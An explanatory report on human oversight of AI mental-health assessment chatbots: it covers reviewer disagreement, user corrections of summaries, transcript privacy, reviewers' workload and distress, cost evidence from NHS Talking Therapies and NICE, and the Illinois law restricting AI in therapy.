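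When two reviewers disagree, the service should record both opinions and the reasons for them, as well as the outcome. The developer should also know if one reviewer repeatedly objects to how a tool asks about self-harm and is overruled each time. The same records should be kept for software that scores conversations, because calibrating a model on clinicians' average ratings hides their disagreements. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before rating and sending the cases that divide them to closer human review, but their study did not test either proposal. The evidence on narrower questions is better, because the studies above measured agreement on some of them, but high agreement shows only that reviewers are consistent.

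Many evaluations of AI for mental health involve no experts, so they can't show how far experts agree. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers on mental health from five years of the main archive of computational linguistics research. Half relied entirely on automatic measures, such as how closely a model's output matched a reference text, and slightly more than half had no human evaluation.

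In a further 29%, people judged the results, but none of them were mental-health experts. Arnaout and colleagues describe this figure in one place as a share of all the papers and in another as a share of those with human evaluation. Depending on which is right, experts took part in somewhere between a sixth and a third of the papers. Most of this work is research on methods, and few of the systems were ready for patients. But a developer who cites one of these papers as evidence that a tool is accurate should be able to say who judged it, how many judges there were, and how often they disagreed.

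## What users can check and who may read their conversations

Users can help by correcting their own assessments, because they know what they meant and reviewers who have only a transcript must guess. People who have lived with mental-health problems can also judge a tool on behalf of others who will use it, and every user has an interest in who reads what they typed. These roles are separate. A man may know that the software has misunderstood him but not whether its questions would suit a teenager, and he may object to a stranger reading even an accurate transcript.

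### What only the user knows

The man who referred himself to Talking Therapies wrote that he dreads meetings because he feels everyone is watching him. A summary might turn this into "believes that others are watching him", which a clinician could take for paranoia. Perhaps he only meant that he blushes when he speaks and thinks his colleagues notice. The man could explain in one sentence what he meant, which a second clinician couldn't work out from the transcript.

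Users can also correct plain facts that they are unlikely to get wrong, such as whether they have already had an operation. In the Boston trial of AMIE, the software summarised the patient's account and invited corrections before suggesting any diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues report that in one conversation it described an operation as upcoming when the patient had already had it, and the supervising doctor corrected the error.

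AI summaries seem to be weakest on the things the user knows best. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* compared AI summaries of clinical conversations with summaries written by people. The AI summaries were less accurate and added more information that nobody had mentioned. They also did poorly at capturing what the patient valued and personal and emotional matters, which make up much of a mental-health assessment.

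Users are less likely to notice that a fact is missing if they don't know it matters. The woman with the stomach ulcer got a summary from g-AMIE that left out her ibuprofen, and she had no obvious reason to connect headache pills with stomach pain.

Severity and risk are harder still for users to check. Someone who has felt low for ten years may think of it as their personality, and someone who is becoming manic may feel better than ever and cross out "sleeps three hours a night" as irrelevant. Some illnesses reduce insight, the clinical term for the ability to recognise one's own illness.

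Experts disagree about how far this should limit what patients see. The German psychiatrists interviewed for *Psychiatrists' perceptions of conditions and consequences* supported open notes (clinical notes that patients can read online) but wanted to restrict access during acute illness. The international panel in *The benefits and harms of open notes in mental health* disagreed that open notes would harm people who were suicidal or had serious diagnoses, and agreed that reading notes could help patients correct errors, including clinicians' misinterpretations. The psychiatrists had never worked with open notes, and the panel was also giving opinions, so neither source settles the question. The disagreement matters less for an AI assessment if the user's corrections are added to the report without replacing anything in it, because a user without insight can then dispute a warning but can't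 remove it.

### How a correction step could work

Suppose the chatbot ends by showing the man a page headed "What you told us". The page lists short statements, each beside the answer it came from, and leaves out the suggested diagnoses. He can mark a statement as wrong, rewrite it or add something. He changes "believes that others are watching him" to "worries that colleagues notice him blushing". The software keeps its original sentence next to his, and the clinician reads both before the interview.

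The clinician needs both the original and the edited version because the software may have misunderstood the user, the user may have explained themselves badly, or they may have told the truth and later regretted it. If a user crosses out a sentence about wishing they were dead, their original answer should stay in the report, any alert should still go out, and the clinician should ask them about the change.

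The user and the clinician should also read the same sentences. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* observes that clinicians' notes are often full of technical terms and abbreviations that patients find hard to follow. AI can rewrite them in plainer language. But if the clinician reads a technical version and the man approves a plain one, he has not checked the text that affects his care.

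The best evidence on what users would find comes from patients reading clinicians' notes. *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care* (Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 12,334 people through Sweden's national patient portal. About a quarter of them had sought mental-health care in the previous two years.

| | Mental-health patients (3,131) | Other patients (9,203) |
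|---|---|---|
| Found something wrong in their record | 50.7% | 36.0% |
| Found something missing | 34.8% | 26.4% |
| Felt offended by something they read | 37.8% | 17.6% |
| Did nothing, among those who found something wrong or missing | 41.3% | 42.2% |

The mental-health patients were younger and more often women, but the gap in errors remained when Bärkås and colleagues compared groups of the same age and sex. Half of the mental-health patients who found an error called the worst one very important.

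Nobody checked whether the errors patients reported were real. Patients answered about their whole health record, so some of the errors probably had nothing to do with mental health. The invitation appeared inside the portal, where it reached people who already read their notes. Still, the figures are believable. According to *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, earlier research suggests that at least half of electronic health records contain an error, and few health systems have a routine way to check notes for accuracy.

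The last row of the table matters most for a correction step. About four in ten patients did nothing about the errors, although Bärkås and colleagues write "most" in their abstract. Another 26% told a health professional at their next visit, and 19% phoned the clinic. Patients couldn't correct a record online through the Swedish portal, so a correction button beside each sentence would probably bring in more corrections. It wouldn't help people who keep quiet for fear of seeming difficult, which Bärkås and colleagues suggest is another reason patients did nothing.

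Experts quoted in *Preparing Patients and Clinicians for Open Notes in Mental Health* recommend telling patients in advance what to do about anything they consider wrong or misunderstood, and sorting it out together at the next session. An assessment tool could prepare users with one line above the summary, such as "People often change something here."

### An opportunity to correct, not a duty

The man's approval does not prove that the summary is right, though a service might treat it as proof. If four in ten Swedish patients did nothing about a fault they had noticed, a user who changes nothing may not agree with the summary. He may be tired, or in no state to read closely.

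*A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026), an interview study, shows how readily people take on this kind of responsibility. Its 20 participants were UK adults with conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder who used general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for emotional support rather than assessment. They had worked out their own safety rules. One, a teacher, said that if things were bad enough, "ChatGPT is not the answer". Another removed identifying details from documents before sharing them, and a third thought people should be careful to tell ChatGPT only what was socially acceptable.

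Purohit and Heuer regard this as a sign of competence, but they object to relying on it. They argue that society can't expect someone who needs help to judge reliably whether a problem is mild enough for a chatbot, because that is itself a clinical assessment. They want companies to provide the safeguards, and governments, insurers and health systems to make sure people can see a professional in time.

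The sample makes their objection stronger. All 20 users had been in therapy, and several said it had taught them what a chatbot couldn't do. Purohit and Heuer had also excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Other users will probably be worse at setting limits. None of the 20 mentioned the chatbot making things up. Purohit and Heuer think it would be surprising if it never had, so even these careful users may not have noticed.

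How much a tool's makers can fairly leave to its users may depend on what the makers promise. For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 experts about chatbots for people without a diagnosed illness. The experts compared some chatbots to nutritional supplements, whose makers guarantee very little, and others to over-the-counter medicines, whose makers are responsible for a specific effect. An assessment tool that a health service gives to people seeking treatment is much more like the medicines.

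AI scribes, which write up consultations, are a related kind of software. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance on these scribes, found that the guidance it examined relies on clinicians to verify the text. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, requires its members to "verify and validate" AI content before it enters a patient's record. The review also warns that automation bias makes this safeguard unreliable. That is a good reason to let users check as well, though clinicians should still check just as carefully.

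A user should be able to skip the page for correcting the summary without losing their place in the queue. The clinician should then see in the report that the user hasn't checked the summary. If the user does check it and misses a mistake, the service should still take responsibility for the mistake.

### Judging a tool on behalf of others

People with lived experience can help before a tool reaches anyone who is ill. In *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, Parks, Travers and colleagues (2025) argue that such people should help write the criteria for mental-health chatbots and rate conversations, so that developers can adjust automated scoring to match their judgements. They also argue that professionals posing as patients will miss many of the ways a chatbot can go wrong, because real patients use it in ways nobody planned. All six authors work for Unmind, which sells such a chatbot,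 and their article is an opinion piece with no new data. Their point applies at least as well to assessment, because a clinician who knows what a screening question is for will rarely misread it as a patient might.

A few volunteers may be very unlike the people most at risk. Parks and colleagues quote a patient who gets a lot out of therapy chatbots because they know the therapeutic approaches and how to ask for what they need, but who wouldn't trust the chatbots with the average consumer. This supports the case for testing with ordinary users, but it also suggests that the people who volunteer tend to be as well informed as this patient.

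*Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* describes a chatbot that asks people about back pain. In a video call of 30 to 40 minutes, its developers showed a short recording of someone else using the chatbot to a consumer panel of only eight people, six of them patients, who then commented on it. People can tell from a recording whether a question sounds rude, but they would have to use the chatbot themselves to learn how it feels to answer while in pain.

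When NICE evaluated the Talking Therapies tools, it received 433 responses to a questionnaire for people who had used the service. Of these people, 82% were willing to use digital technology before an assessment, mentioning convenience, flexibility and a sense of control over the information they gave. Others worried about privacy, found it hard to describe symptoms digitally or preferred to talk to a person.

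The 82% offers limited reassurance. Women made up 74% of the respondents, and people aged 25 to 59 made up 73%. All respondents had already entered the service, so the survey couldn't include people who gave up on a chatbot halfway through and never came back. NICE noted that people with low motivation or cognitive difficulties might do this. Respondents also said what they would be willing to use, not whether a particular tool had understood them.

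The patient experts who advised NICE's committee raised more specific concerns, most of which a survey about willingness would not have revealed. They worried that a tool might make implicit judgements about someone's condition, send people to the wrong service or influence their treatment without a formal assessment. They also asked whether anyone would take proper account of users' feedback.

A user panel doesn't have to be representative to find a fault. If one member who learned English as an adult misunderstands a question about "feeling down", the developer needs to rewrite it, whether she represents 1% of users or 20%. But a panel's approval is much weaker evidence than its complaints. Eight people liking a demonstration doesn't show that the service is safe for someone who hears voices. A service therefore has to look for people who don't volunteer, for example through crisis teams,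 interpreters and follow-up calls to users who abandoned the chat.

Cooper and colleagues give a different reason for caution. They chose not to interview users because they were interested in harms that nobody can yet observe or measure well, and they thought users' experiences of existing tools would not reveal those harms. This is reasonable for a harm such as a gradual delay in seeking help, which a user may never connect with a chatbot. It is less persuasive for confusing questions and false summaries, which users encounter directly.

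Users' ratings also measure something different from clinicians' ratings. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults without known mental-health disorders used Google chatbots to prepare for medical appointments. Google's parent company paid for the study, and Google employees wrote it. Users rated how prepared and satisfied they felt, while clinicians rated the safety and completeness of a sample of the same conversations. The two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues conclude that neither patient satisfaction nor clinical quality guarantees the other.

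The result probably exaggerates the gap. Only one clinician rated each conversation and most of the safety ratings were high, both of which make a correlation harder to find. Tan and colleagues also tested only for correlations of at least moderate strength. Their conclusion is still sensible. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), Australian consumers strongly preferred GPT-4's summary of a consultation to a clinician's, and thought it captured the key issues better and showed more empathy. This preference can't show whether either summary left out something important.

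In the Boston trial, however, patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than the clinicians did on the qualities that both groups judged.

### Who needs to read a transcript, and with whose name on it

Users may accept a care provider reading their chatbot conversations but not a software engineer doing so. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants wanted his care provider to be able to review his conversations, and another thought ChatGPT should tell her therapist how she was feeling.

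| Reader | Reason to read | How much they need | Do they need to know who the user is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | To assess and treat the user | The report, with the full transcript to hand | Yes |
| Quality reviewer | To judge how the tool handled the conversation | Whole conversations, but only some of them | Only to act on a danger that the tool missed |
| Developer's staff | To find and fix faults | Passages that show the fault, or invented cases based on them | Rarely |

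In the Boston trial, a doctor watched each conversation live through screen sharing, and the doctor who later saw the patient received the transcript. Google, which developed AMIE, received transcripts only after a hospital employee had removed identifying details by hand and a member of the study team had checked the result. Patients had signed a consent form, and the invitation told them that refusing would not affect their care. Even so, many gave a neutral answer when asked whether they trusted AMIE to keep their information confidential, and some brought up privacy in interviews.

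When the treating clinician will read the conversation, telling users so (notice) matters more than letting them refuse (consent), because a clinician can't assess someone without knowing what they said. Users can still choose not to use the chatbot, but only if the service offers another way to access it, as NICE's committee recommended. The committee noted that people experiencing domestic violence or insecure housing may avoid digital services because they worry about confidentiality. For them, a phone call may be the only acceptable route.

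Quality review is easier to make optional, but if people with the most sensitive histories are the most likely to refuse, a random sample of the remaining conversations will not show how the tool treats all users. A service could try to reduce refusals by explaining the review better or by limiting what reviewers see. If the developer also wants to train its software on transcripts, it should ask for that permission separately, because a user who wants someone to catch mistakes has not thereby agreed to have their conversations used for training.

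Removing identifying details helps protect users, but it works much better on forms than on personal stories. The Boston staff followed the American "Safe Harbor" standard, which lists kinds of information to remove, such as names and phone numbers. Suppose a user writes that he is the only male midwife in his town and hasn't slept since his brother drowned at the regatta. The passage contains no name, but many people in the town could identify him. If the service deletes the references to the regatta and the brother, a reviewer can no longer judge whether the tool responded properly to his grief. Transcripts also contain details about partners, parents and employers, whom nobody has asked for permission.

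If transcripts were completely anonymous, a quality reviewer who found a suicide threat that the tool had missed couldn't get help to the user. The service can instead give each transcript a code, keep the list that links codes to names away from the reviewers, and have someone on duty who can look up a name in an emergency. It should tell users about this arrangement and shouldn't call their transcripts anonymous, because it can still trace them.

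Checking 100 transcripts by hand, as in Boston, is manageable. A service with hundreds of thousands of users would need software to do most of the checking and people to review a sample for names the software missed.

### Whether people write less when someone will read it

Some people tell a machine things they would not tell a person. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants had withheld information from his therapist but felt free to share it with ChatGPT, because he knew it wouldn't judge him. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more willing to share personal information with a machine-operated agent than with a human-operated one. If this is generally true, telling users that a person will read what they write could make an assessment less complete.

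A more recent experiment, reported in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. The researchers asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, but the questioner was a chatbot, a doctor typing on a computer or a doctor in the room. Average willingness to disclose was 3.85 for the chatbot, 4.23 for the typing doctor and 4.78 for the doctor in the room.

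The difference between the typing doctor and the chatbot could be due to chance. Many people in the typing-doctor group also seem to have believed they were dealing with a machine. Their average agreement that it was a machine was 5.12 out of 7, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group. The experiment therefore shows little about whether a human behind the screen makes people hold back. It shows more clearly that people expected to say more face to face, but they were only imagining the conversation, and people with real hallucinations would find it harder to be frank about them.

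Neither experiment compared users who expected a clinician to read the transcript with users of the same chatbot who didn't. A service could come close to this comparison without deceiving anyone by showing every user a truthful notice, randomly varying how prominent and detailed it is, and comparing what users tell the chatbot with what they later tell the clinician.

The comparison with the interview matters because people who report more symptoms aren't always answering more accurately. *Effects of Anonymity versus Examinee Name on a Measure of Depressive Symptoms* cites earlier research suggesting that anonymity can inflate scores and make people feel less responsible for their answers. A user who reports fewer symptoms after reading the notice may be hiding some or may be answering more carefully.

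People may mind having their name attached to a conversation more than having someone read it. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study of sexual-health chatbots, participants were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that identified them. Talking Therapies users have to give contact details before describing any symptoms, so the service can't offer anonymity, but it can say exactly who will read the conversation. "Your clinician will read this before you speak" is much more informative than "conversations may be reviewed for quality". The chatbot could also let users mark a passage for their clinician only, so that they can write about what they are most ashamed of without wondering who else will see it.

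## What review costs clinicians, users and study participants

Reading people's accounts of their worst moments takes time and concentration, and it can be upsetting. A service that promises human review needs enough reviewers and enough hours for them to do the work. Review also burdens users and the clinicians who volunteer for studies of AI assessment tools.

### The hours it takes to read everything

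Clients of Grow Therapy, which uses selective review, hold about 35,000 conversations a month with its coaching tool, based on the ten-month total that Scult and colleagues report. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each conversation, reading them all would take about 2,900 hours a month. The company would need nearly 20 clinicians, each doing nothing but review for 150 hours a month.

Reading the transcript of a short assessment probably takes about five minutes. In the Johns Hopkins study, GPT-4o sent 26 or 29 messages per interview, and Shi and colleagues report that these averaged 22 words. If the patient's replies were as long, the transcript would be about 1,200 words, which takes five minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Comparing the transcript with the tool's report and writing down a verdict would take more time.

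| Average time per conversation | Read all 35,000 | Read 10% | Read 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,167 hours (7.8 clinicians) | 117 hours (0.8) | 12 hours (0.1) |
| 5 minutes | 2,917 hours (19.4 clinicians) | 292 hours (1.9) | 29 hours (0.2) |
| 15 minutes | 8,750 hours (58.3 clinicians) | 875 hours (5.8) | 88 hours (0.6) |

Reviewing 10% of conversations takes more than 10% of the time needed to review them all if the selected conversations are longer than average, as Grow Therapy's probably are. If each selected conversation took 15 minutes to review, the company would need about six clinicians instead of two.

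Scult and colleagues consider it impractical for clinicians to read every conversation, which is probably true for a central team. But the company has more than 25,000 therapists in its network, and over half have at least one client who uses the tool. If those therapists shared the 35,000 monthly conversations, they would average fewer than three each, or about 14 minutes of reading a month. The total would still be 2,900 hours, and therapists would be giving up their own time unless the company paid them for it. Some would also have many more conversations to read than others.

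Review would take a similar amount of time in NHS Talking Therapies. The practitioners surveyed by Mircea and colleagues carried out an average of 8.5 assessments a week, so spending five minutes reading a transcript before each one would add about 42 minutes a week. The busiest practitioner did 36 assessments a week and would need three hours.

### How much time the tools save

An assessment tool may save clinicians enough time to offset the time they spend reading its output. Rollwage and colleagues, most of them Limbic employees, compared 64,862 patients at nine Talking Therapies services, a third of whom had referred themselves through Limbic Access. The clinician's assessment averaged 41.6 minutes for patients who had used Limbic Access and 54.4 minutes for the rest. The study reports the difference as 12.7 minutes.

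Patients were not randomly assigned to the chatbot, and those who used it had slightly milder problems. The difference in assessment length remained after Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for each patient's assigned treatment level. However, chatbot users with mild scores could get shorter appointments, so some assessments may have been shorter because the clinician had less time.

A second comparison has the same weakness. Among people who used the chatbot, assessments took 40.6 minutes for those who answered the clinical questions and 52.8 minutes for the 686 who did not. Rollwage and colleagues take this as a sign that having the information in advance saves time. But without scores, the service had no basis for giving those 686 people a short appointment.

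The study's recovery figures are another reason for caution. Of the chatbot users who finished treatment, 58% recovered, compared with 27.4% of other patients. Among chatbot users who had skipped the clinical questions, 46.9% recovered, even though their clinicians had no extra information to work from. Only 153 people in that group finished treatment, but the gap suggests that people who chose the chatbot differed from other patients in ways the analysis missed, such as motivation. They may also have been quicker to interview. Rollwage and colleagues cite another evaluation in which services that adopted the tool improved overall. That makes differences between patients less likely to explain the whole gap in recovery, but it doesn't establish how many minutes the tool saves.

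The 12.7-minute saving also leaves out the time spent reading the transcript beforehand, because the study timed only the assessment. A clinician who read for five minutes would still save 7.7 minutes, but one who spent 15 minutes reading a long, free-form conversation would lose time. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the net saving "remains uncertain".

The service also has to pay for the software. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025) gives the price of Limbic Access as £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, depending on volume. If a clinician's time costs £40 an hour (an assumed figure), 7.7 minutes are worth about £5.10, which covers the lower price but not the higher one. NICE's committee was more optimistic, describing the time savings needed to cover the licence as minimal. It noted that even if the tool saved no time, a health gain of 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years per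 referral would make it worth buying. That is equivalent to less than three hours in full health. But these calculations include only the licence price, and NICE's clinical experts warned that the checks needed to show the software is safe can be expensive.

### Preparing from a report and auditing one

Clinicians who use Limbic's reports say they find assessments easier. Mircea and colleagues asked 131 practitioners in nine Talking Therapies services about the assessments they had done in the previous 30 days. Each practitioner answered the same questions twice, first about assessments with a Limbic report and then about those without one.

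| Average score, from 0 to 6 | With the tool's report | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (higher is better) | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Ease of the tasks in an assessment (higher is better) | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Cognitive load (lower is better) | 3.5 | 3.9 |

"Wellbeing" here means how practitioners felt about the assessments, such as how confident or anxious they were, not their general mental health. The report helped practitioners most with feeling prepared and finishing on time. It did not significantly change how hard they felt they had to work or how successful they felt.

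These results are plausible, since meeting a stranger is less stressful after reading about their problems. But they may be biased. The company's researchers recruited practitioners at team meetings, wrote two of the three scales themselves and relied on what people remembered. Patients chose their own referral route, so the assessments with reports may have been easier. According to the abstract, the associations were stronger for clinicians with heavier workloads, but this was true only of the second row in the table.

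The survey is also about preparing for an assessment, which takes a different kind of effort from auditing one. A practitioner preparing for an assessment looks for a place to start. If the report lists "panic attacks, mostly on trains", they can ask about trains, and the user will correct them if the software got it wrong. An auditor has to decide whether the report is right without asking anyone. They must keep the report in mind while reading the transcript, think of questions the software should have asked, and write a judgement they can defend. They usually find nothing wrong, then repeat the process with the next report.

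Some of the reduction in effort may come from checking less. If practitioners feel less burdened because the report already gives a likely diagnosis, they will feel less relief once the service asks them to verify it. A service therefore can't use the survey to argue that its staff have energy to spare for review. The reviewing doctors in Google's g-AMIE trial are a closer comparison. Their reviews took less time than full consultations would have, but were still a separate task.

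### The clinicians that studies don't hear from

Research on these tools also depends on clinicians' limited time. Shi and colleagues first planned for each clinician in the Johns Hopkins study to interview three simulated patients for eight minutes each. They tested this plan with 35 medical students and clinicians. Clinicians frequently ran out of time or gave up at the second or third interview, so the final version asked for one interview of up to 20 minutes and a form about the patient.

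Twenty-one people consented to take part and 12 finished. Seven remained after Shi and colleagues excluded people who were not clinicians, had not completed the form, had sent fewer than five messages or had failed a simple question about the patient. The team had prepared three cases (depression with suicidal thoughts, generalised anxiety and bipolar II disorder), but one case had only one interview. They dropped that interview, which left six clinicians and two cases.

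The whole task took a median of 25.3 minutes. Nobody left during an interview, but many left before the form, which took only 2.8 minutes. Shi and colleagues think that a clearer warning about the form, a smoother transition to it and better incentives would have kept more people. At the same rate of six usable interviews from 21 consenting clinicians, about 105 clinicians would have to consent to produce 30 usable interviews.

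Losing this many people affects the results as well as the sample size. All six clinicians rated the platform easy or very easy to use, but anyone who found it irritating had good reason to leave before rating it. The busiest clinicians are also the least likely to have half an hour free, and their habits matter most to a service that wants to know how review works under pressure. Those who stayed may have been more patient interviewers than their colleagues, or more interested in AI, so it is hard to say whether the study makes clinicians look better or worse than they are. Because each clinician's interviews were cut from three to one, a poor result could also be due to either the clinician or the case.

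A shortage of expert time can also leave a study with one person's judgement as its standard. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested how well software grades the severity of suicide risk in 516 posts from an online forum. One psychiatrist, a co-author, rated all of them. Two colleagues from his department each rated the same 20 posts without pay. The three agreed closely on those 20, but only the co-author rated the other 496.

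### Distress among people who read

The evidence on distress comes from related work, most closely from rating suicidal posts for research. Krishnan and colleagues report no adverse effects among their three psychiatrists, who assess suicide risk routinely and set their own pace. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset for Detecting Presuicidal and Anti-Suicidal* (Buyanov, Yaskova and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project, in which annotators labelled over 50,000 Russian social-media texts. The researchers found no significant harm to wellbeing in trial rounds, but each round had at most 200 texts and the readers were members of the research team. Both results are weak evidence about people who read such material for a living.

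In *Holding the Line*, Sercombe, Devine and colleagues (2024) surveyed 422 people who answer crisis helplines in Australia, most of them volunteers. About 30% had high or very high psychological distress, compared with 10% of the general population. On a distress scale from 10 to 50, those who worked mainly by text chat scored 1.9 points higher than those on the telephone. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it is relevant because transcript reviewers also work only from text. Four in ten respondents said that conversations with uncertain endings had harmed their wellbeing. A quality reviewer could face that uncertainty with every worrying transcript, unless someone tells them what happened to the user.

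The survey can't show that the work caused the distress. Over two-thirds of the supporters had experience of suicide, through their own thoughts or attempts or those of a loved one, and this group was more distressed. Most supporters also found the work satisfying. Findings on harm vary across other helpline studies. *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* reviews ten studies of negative effects. Their results range from 6% of volunteers with moderate or high emotional exhaustion to 77% with symptoms of compassion fatigue, which is stress from engaging with other people's trauma, but the studies measured different things, so no single rate applies. In *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, every worker reported low burnout, and anxiety and stress were lower in the week after a shift than in the week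 before it.

Helpline workers can try to help the caller. *Lessons from insiders*, an article about researchers who study victims of crime, says that lacking a helping role can add to distress, whereas care professionals have the satisfaction of assisting people. If this also applies to transcripts, a quality reviewer may find a conversation harder to read than the clinician treating the user would. People who transcribe recorded interviews are in a similar position, and *Outsourcing Transcription* notes that their psychological safety has received little attention.

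Content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts from online platforms, see more extreme material, including images of child abuse. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About a quarter had moderate to severe distress. Those who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher, on a 40-point scale, than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored about the same as the weekly and monthly group. Having days off from such material may therefore matter more than the exact amount seen. But moderators judged for themselves what counted as distressing, so those who were already unwell may have reported seeing it more often because more of the material upset them.

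Developers' staff can also be exposed to distressing conversations by inventing them. Testing how a system handles an emergency before launch may require somebody to play a suicidal user again and again. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that people who provoke AI systems into harmful replies face risks that moderators don't, because they help to create the material. They cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress, even when she communicated only by text and they knew she wasn't real. Some testers have reported nightmares and guilt, though those in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about the work.

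### What it costs users

Answering an assessment can also be tiring and upsetting for users. Limbic had 32 former patients try its chatbot and comment on its weaknesses. Rollwage and colleagues report that 12 found the list of questions long and potentially overwhelming, and eight found the questions emotionally difficult. In feedback from 42,332 people who used the tool to refer themselves, only 4% of comments were negative, and none of the categories of complaint concerned length or emotional content. The former patients were asked to look for faults, which may explain much of the difference. But people who found the questions too painful to finish would be missing from feedback collected at the end.

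These findings are about answering questions, but a correction page would ask users to reread their answers. Someone who has just typed that their children would be better off without them may not want to see it in a list a minute later. The closest evidence is the Swedish survey, in which many mental-health patients had felt offended by their records, but users may react differently to their own words than to a clinician's. A service could let users check the summary the next day or go through it with the clinician, and it could keep crisis contacts on the page.

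### Pay, limits and the right to stop

Research teams have tried many ways to protect people who read disturbing text, but they have rarely tested whether the protections work. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) lists the usual protections for people who label harmful language: daily limits, a way to opt out, mental-health support and dividing difficult material among team members.

Pay is the simplest cost to arrange. In *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four temporary workers signed consent forms and then rated potentially toxic online text for $15 an hour, about 20 hours a week, for eight weeks. Each earned about $2,400, and clinicians would cost far more. Limbic's survey offered its practitioners entry into a draw for a £10 voucher, which may be enough for a questionnaire but not for regular review. Hourly pay is better than pay per conversation, which lets reviewers earn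 more by skimming.

Clinicians also need time set aside for review, because it is the easiest task to drop when it has to fit between appointments. For an average Talking Therapies practitioner, this would be the 42 minutes a week calculated above.

Limits on exposure vary widely. The *STEMTOX* (2025) project gave annotators 50 toxic memes a day to label, along with a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. *RSD-15K* (2025) describes a project that assigned each annotator 500 items a day for suicide-risk labelling, which would take more than eight hours even at one minute each. A limit on the number of items doesn't control how long reviewers work unless it accounts for item length, since 50 transcripts at five minutes each take over four hours. It would be more sensible to limit hours and to count conversations that involve suicide, abuse or psychosis separately.

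Sending reviewers only flagged conversations saves reading time, but it concentrates the most painful material on a few people. If one conversation in 50 mentions suicide, a reviewer who reads 12 random conversations an hour will see one such conversation about every four hours. If the reviewer gets only flagged conversations, and half of those mention suicide, they will see six an hour. Mixing in random conversations would give reviewers some relief.

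Reading summaries instead of transcripts might be easier for reviewers to bear. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), annotators read official accounts of suicide deaths and had regular debriefs with a supervising expert. The paper cites researchers who had worked with both coroners' reports and suicide notes and found the notes emotionally heavier. A transcript is closer to a note because it is in the person's own words. But reviewers need those words as evidence, so a service can use summaries to spare them only when they don't have to check for omissions.

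Rotating reviewers spreads the burden, and the moderators' results suggest that a break from daily exposure could help. But rotation requires more trained reviewers. A company that needs two full-time reviewers for 10% of its conversations would need four if each spent at most half their time on review. A team with only one or two clinicians has too few people to rotate.

Content moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma-like reactions to other people's experiences) but no less general distress. Spence and DeMarco found that those who worried about confidentiality were worse off on every measure. Distressed people may worry more about who will find out, so the worry isn't necessarily the cause. Still, it makes sense to offer support from outside the company, without managers' involvement. Contractors need particular attention because,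 as Pendse and colleagues point out, many content moderators are not formal employees and may lack benefits that cover mental health care.

Confidentiality is also a problem for stop rules. Buyanov and colleagues referred annotators to two questionnaires, including the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard measure of depression, and expected anyone whose scores were getting worse to stop. This could catch a decline that the reviewer hasn't noticed. But a reviewer who needs the wages has a strong reason to report feeling fine, especially if the employer sees the score. The psychiatrists in *Beyond the Flag* could pause or stop without giving a reason and had no quota or deadline. Paid reviewers would only be free to do the same if they could move to other work without losing income.

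People with lived experience of mental illness should have that choice too. The helpline survey suggests they may find the work more distressing, but if they were excluded, the service would lose their judgement. A service could instead describe the material before they agree to read it, let them decline subjects such as suicide, and pay them the same whichever conversations they choose.

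## What laws and regulators require

A service that finds review slow or expensive can cut it back unless a law or regulator stops it. Few rules deal directly with human review of AI mental-health assessments, and they differ even on whether a clinician's approval makes it acceptable for software to interview a patient.

### Illinois

Illinois restricted AI in mental-health care in August 2025. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a licensed professional may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support" such as preparing therapy notes. The professional stays fully responsible for whatever the software produces. The Act also bars licensed professionals from allowing AI to do any of the following:

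1. make therapeutic decisions on its own;
2. hold any "therapeutic communication" with a client itself;
3. produce treatment plans or recommendations for therapy that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved;
4. detect emotions or mental states.

Only the third ban has an exception for review. When lawmakers include a condition in one clause and leave it out of another, courts often assume they did so on purpose. If a court reads these bans that way, a professional can't make the other three activities lawful by checking the results.

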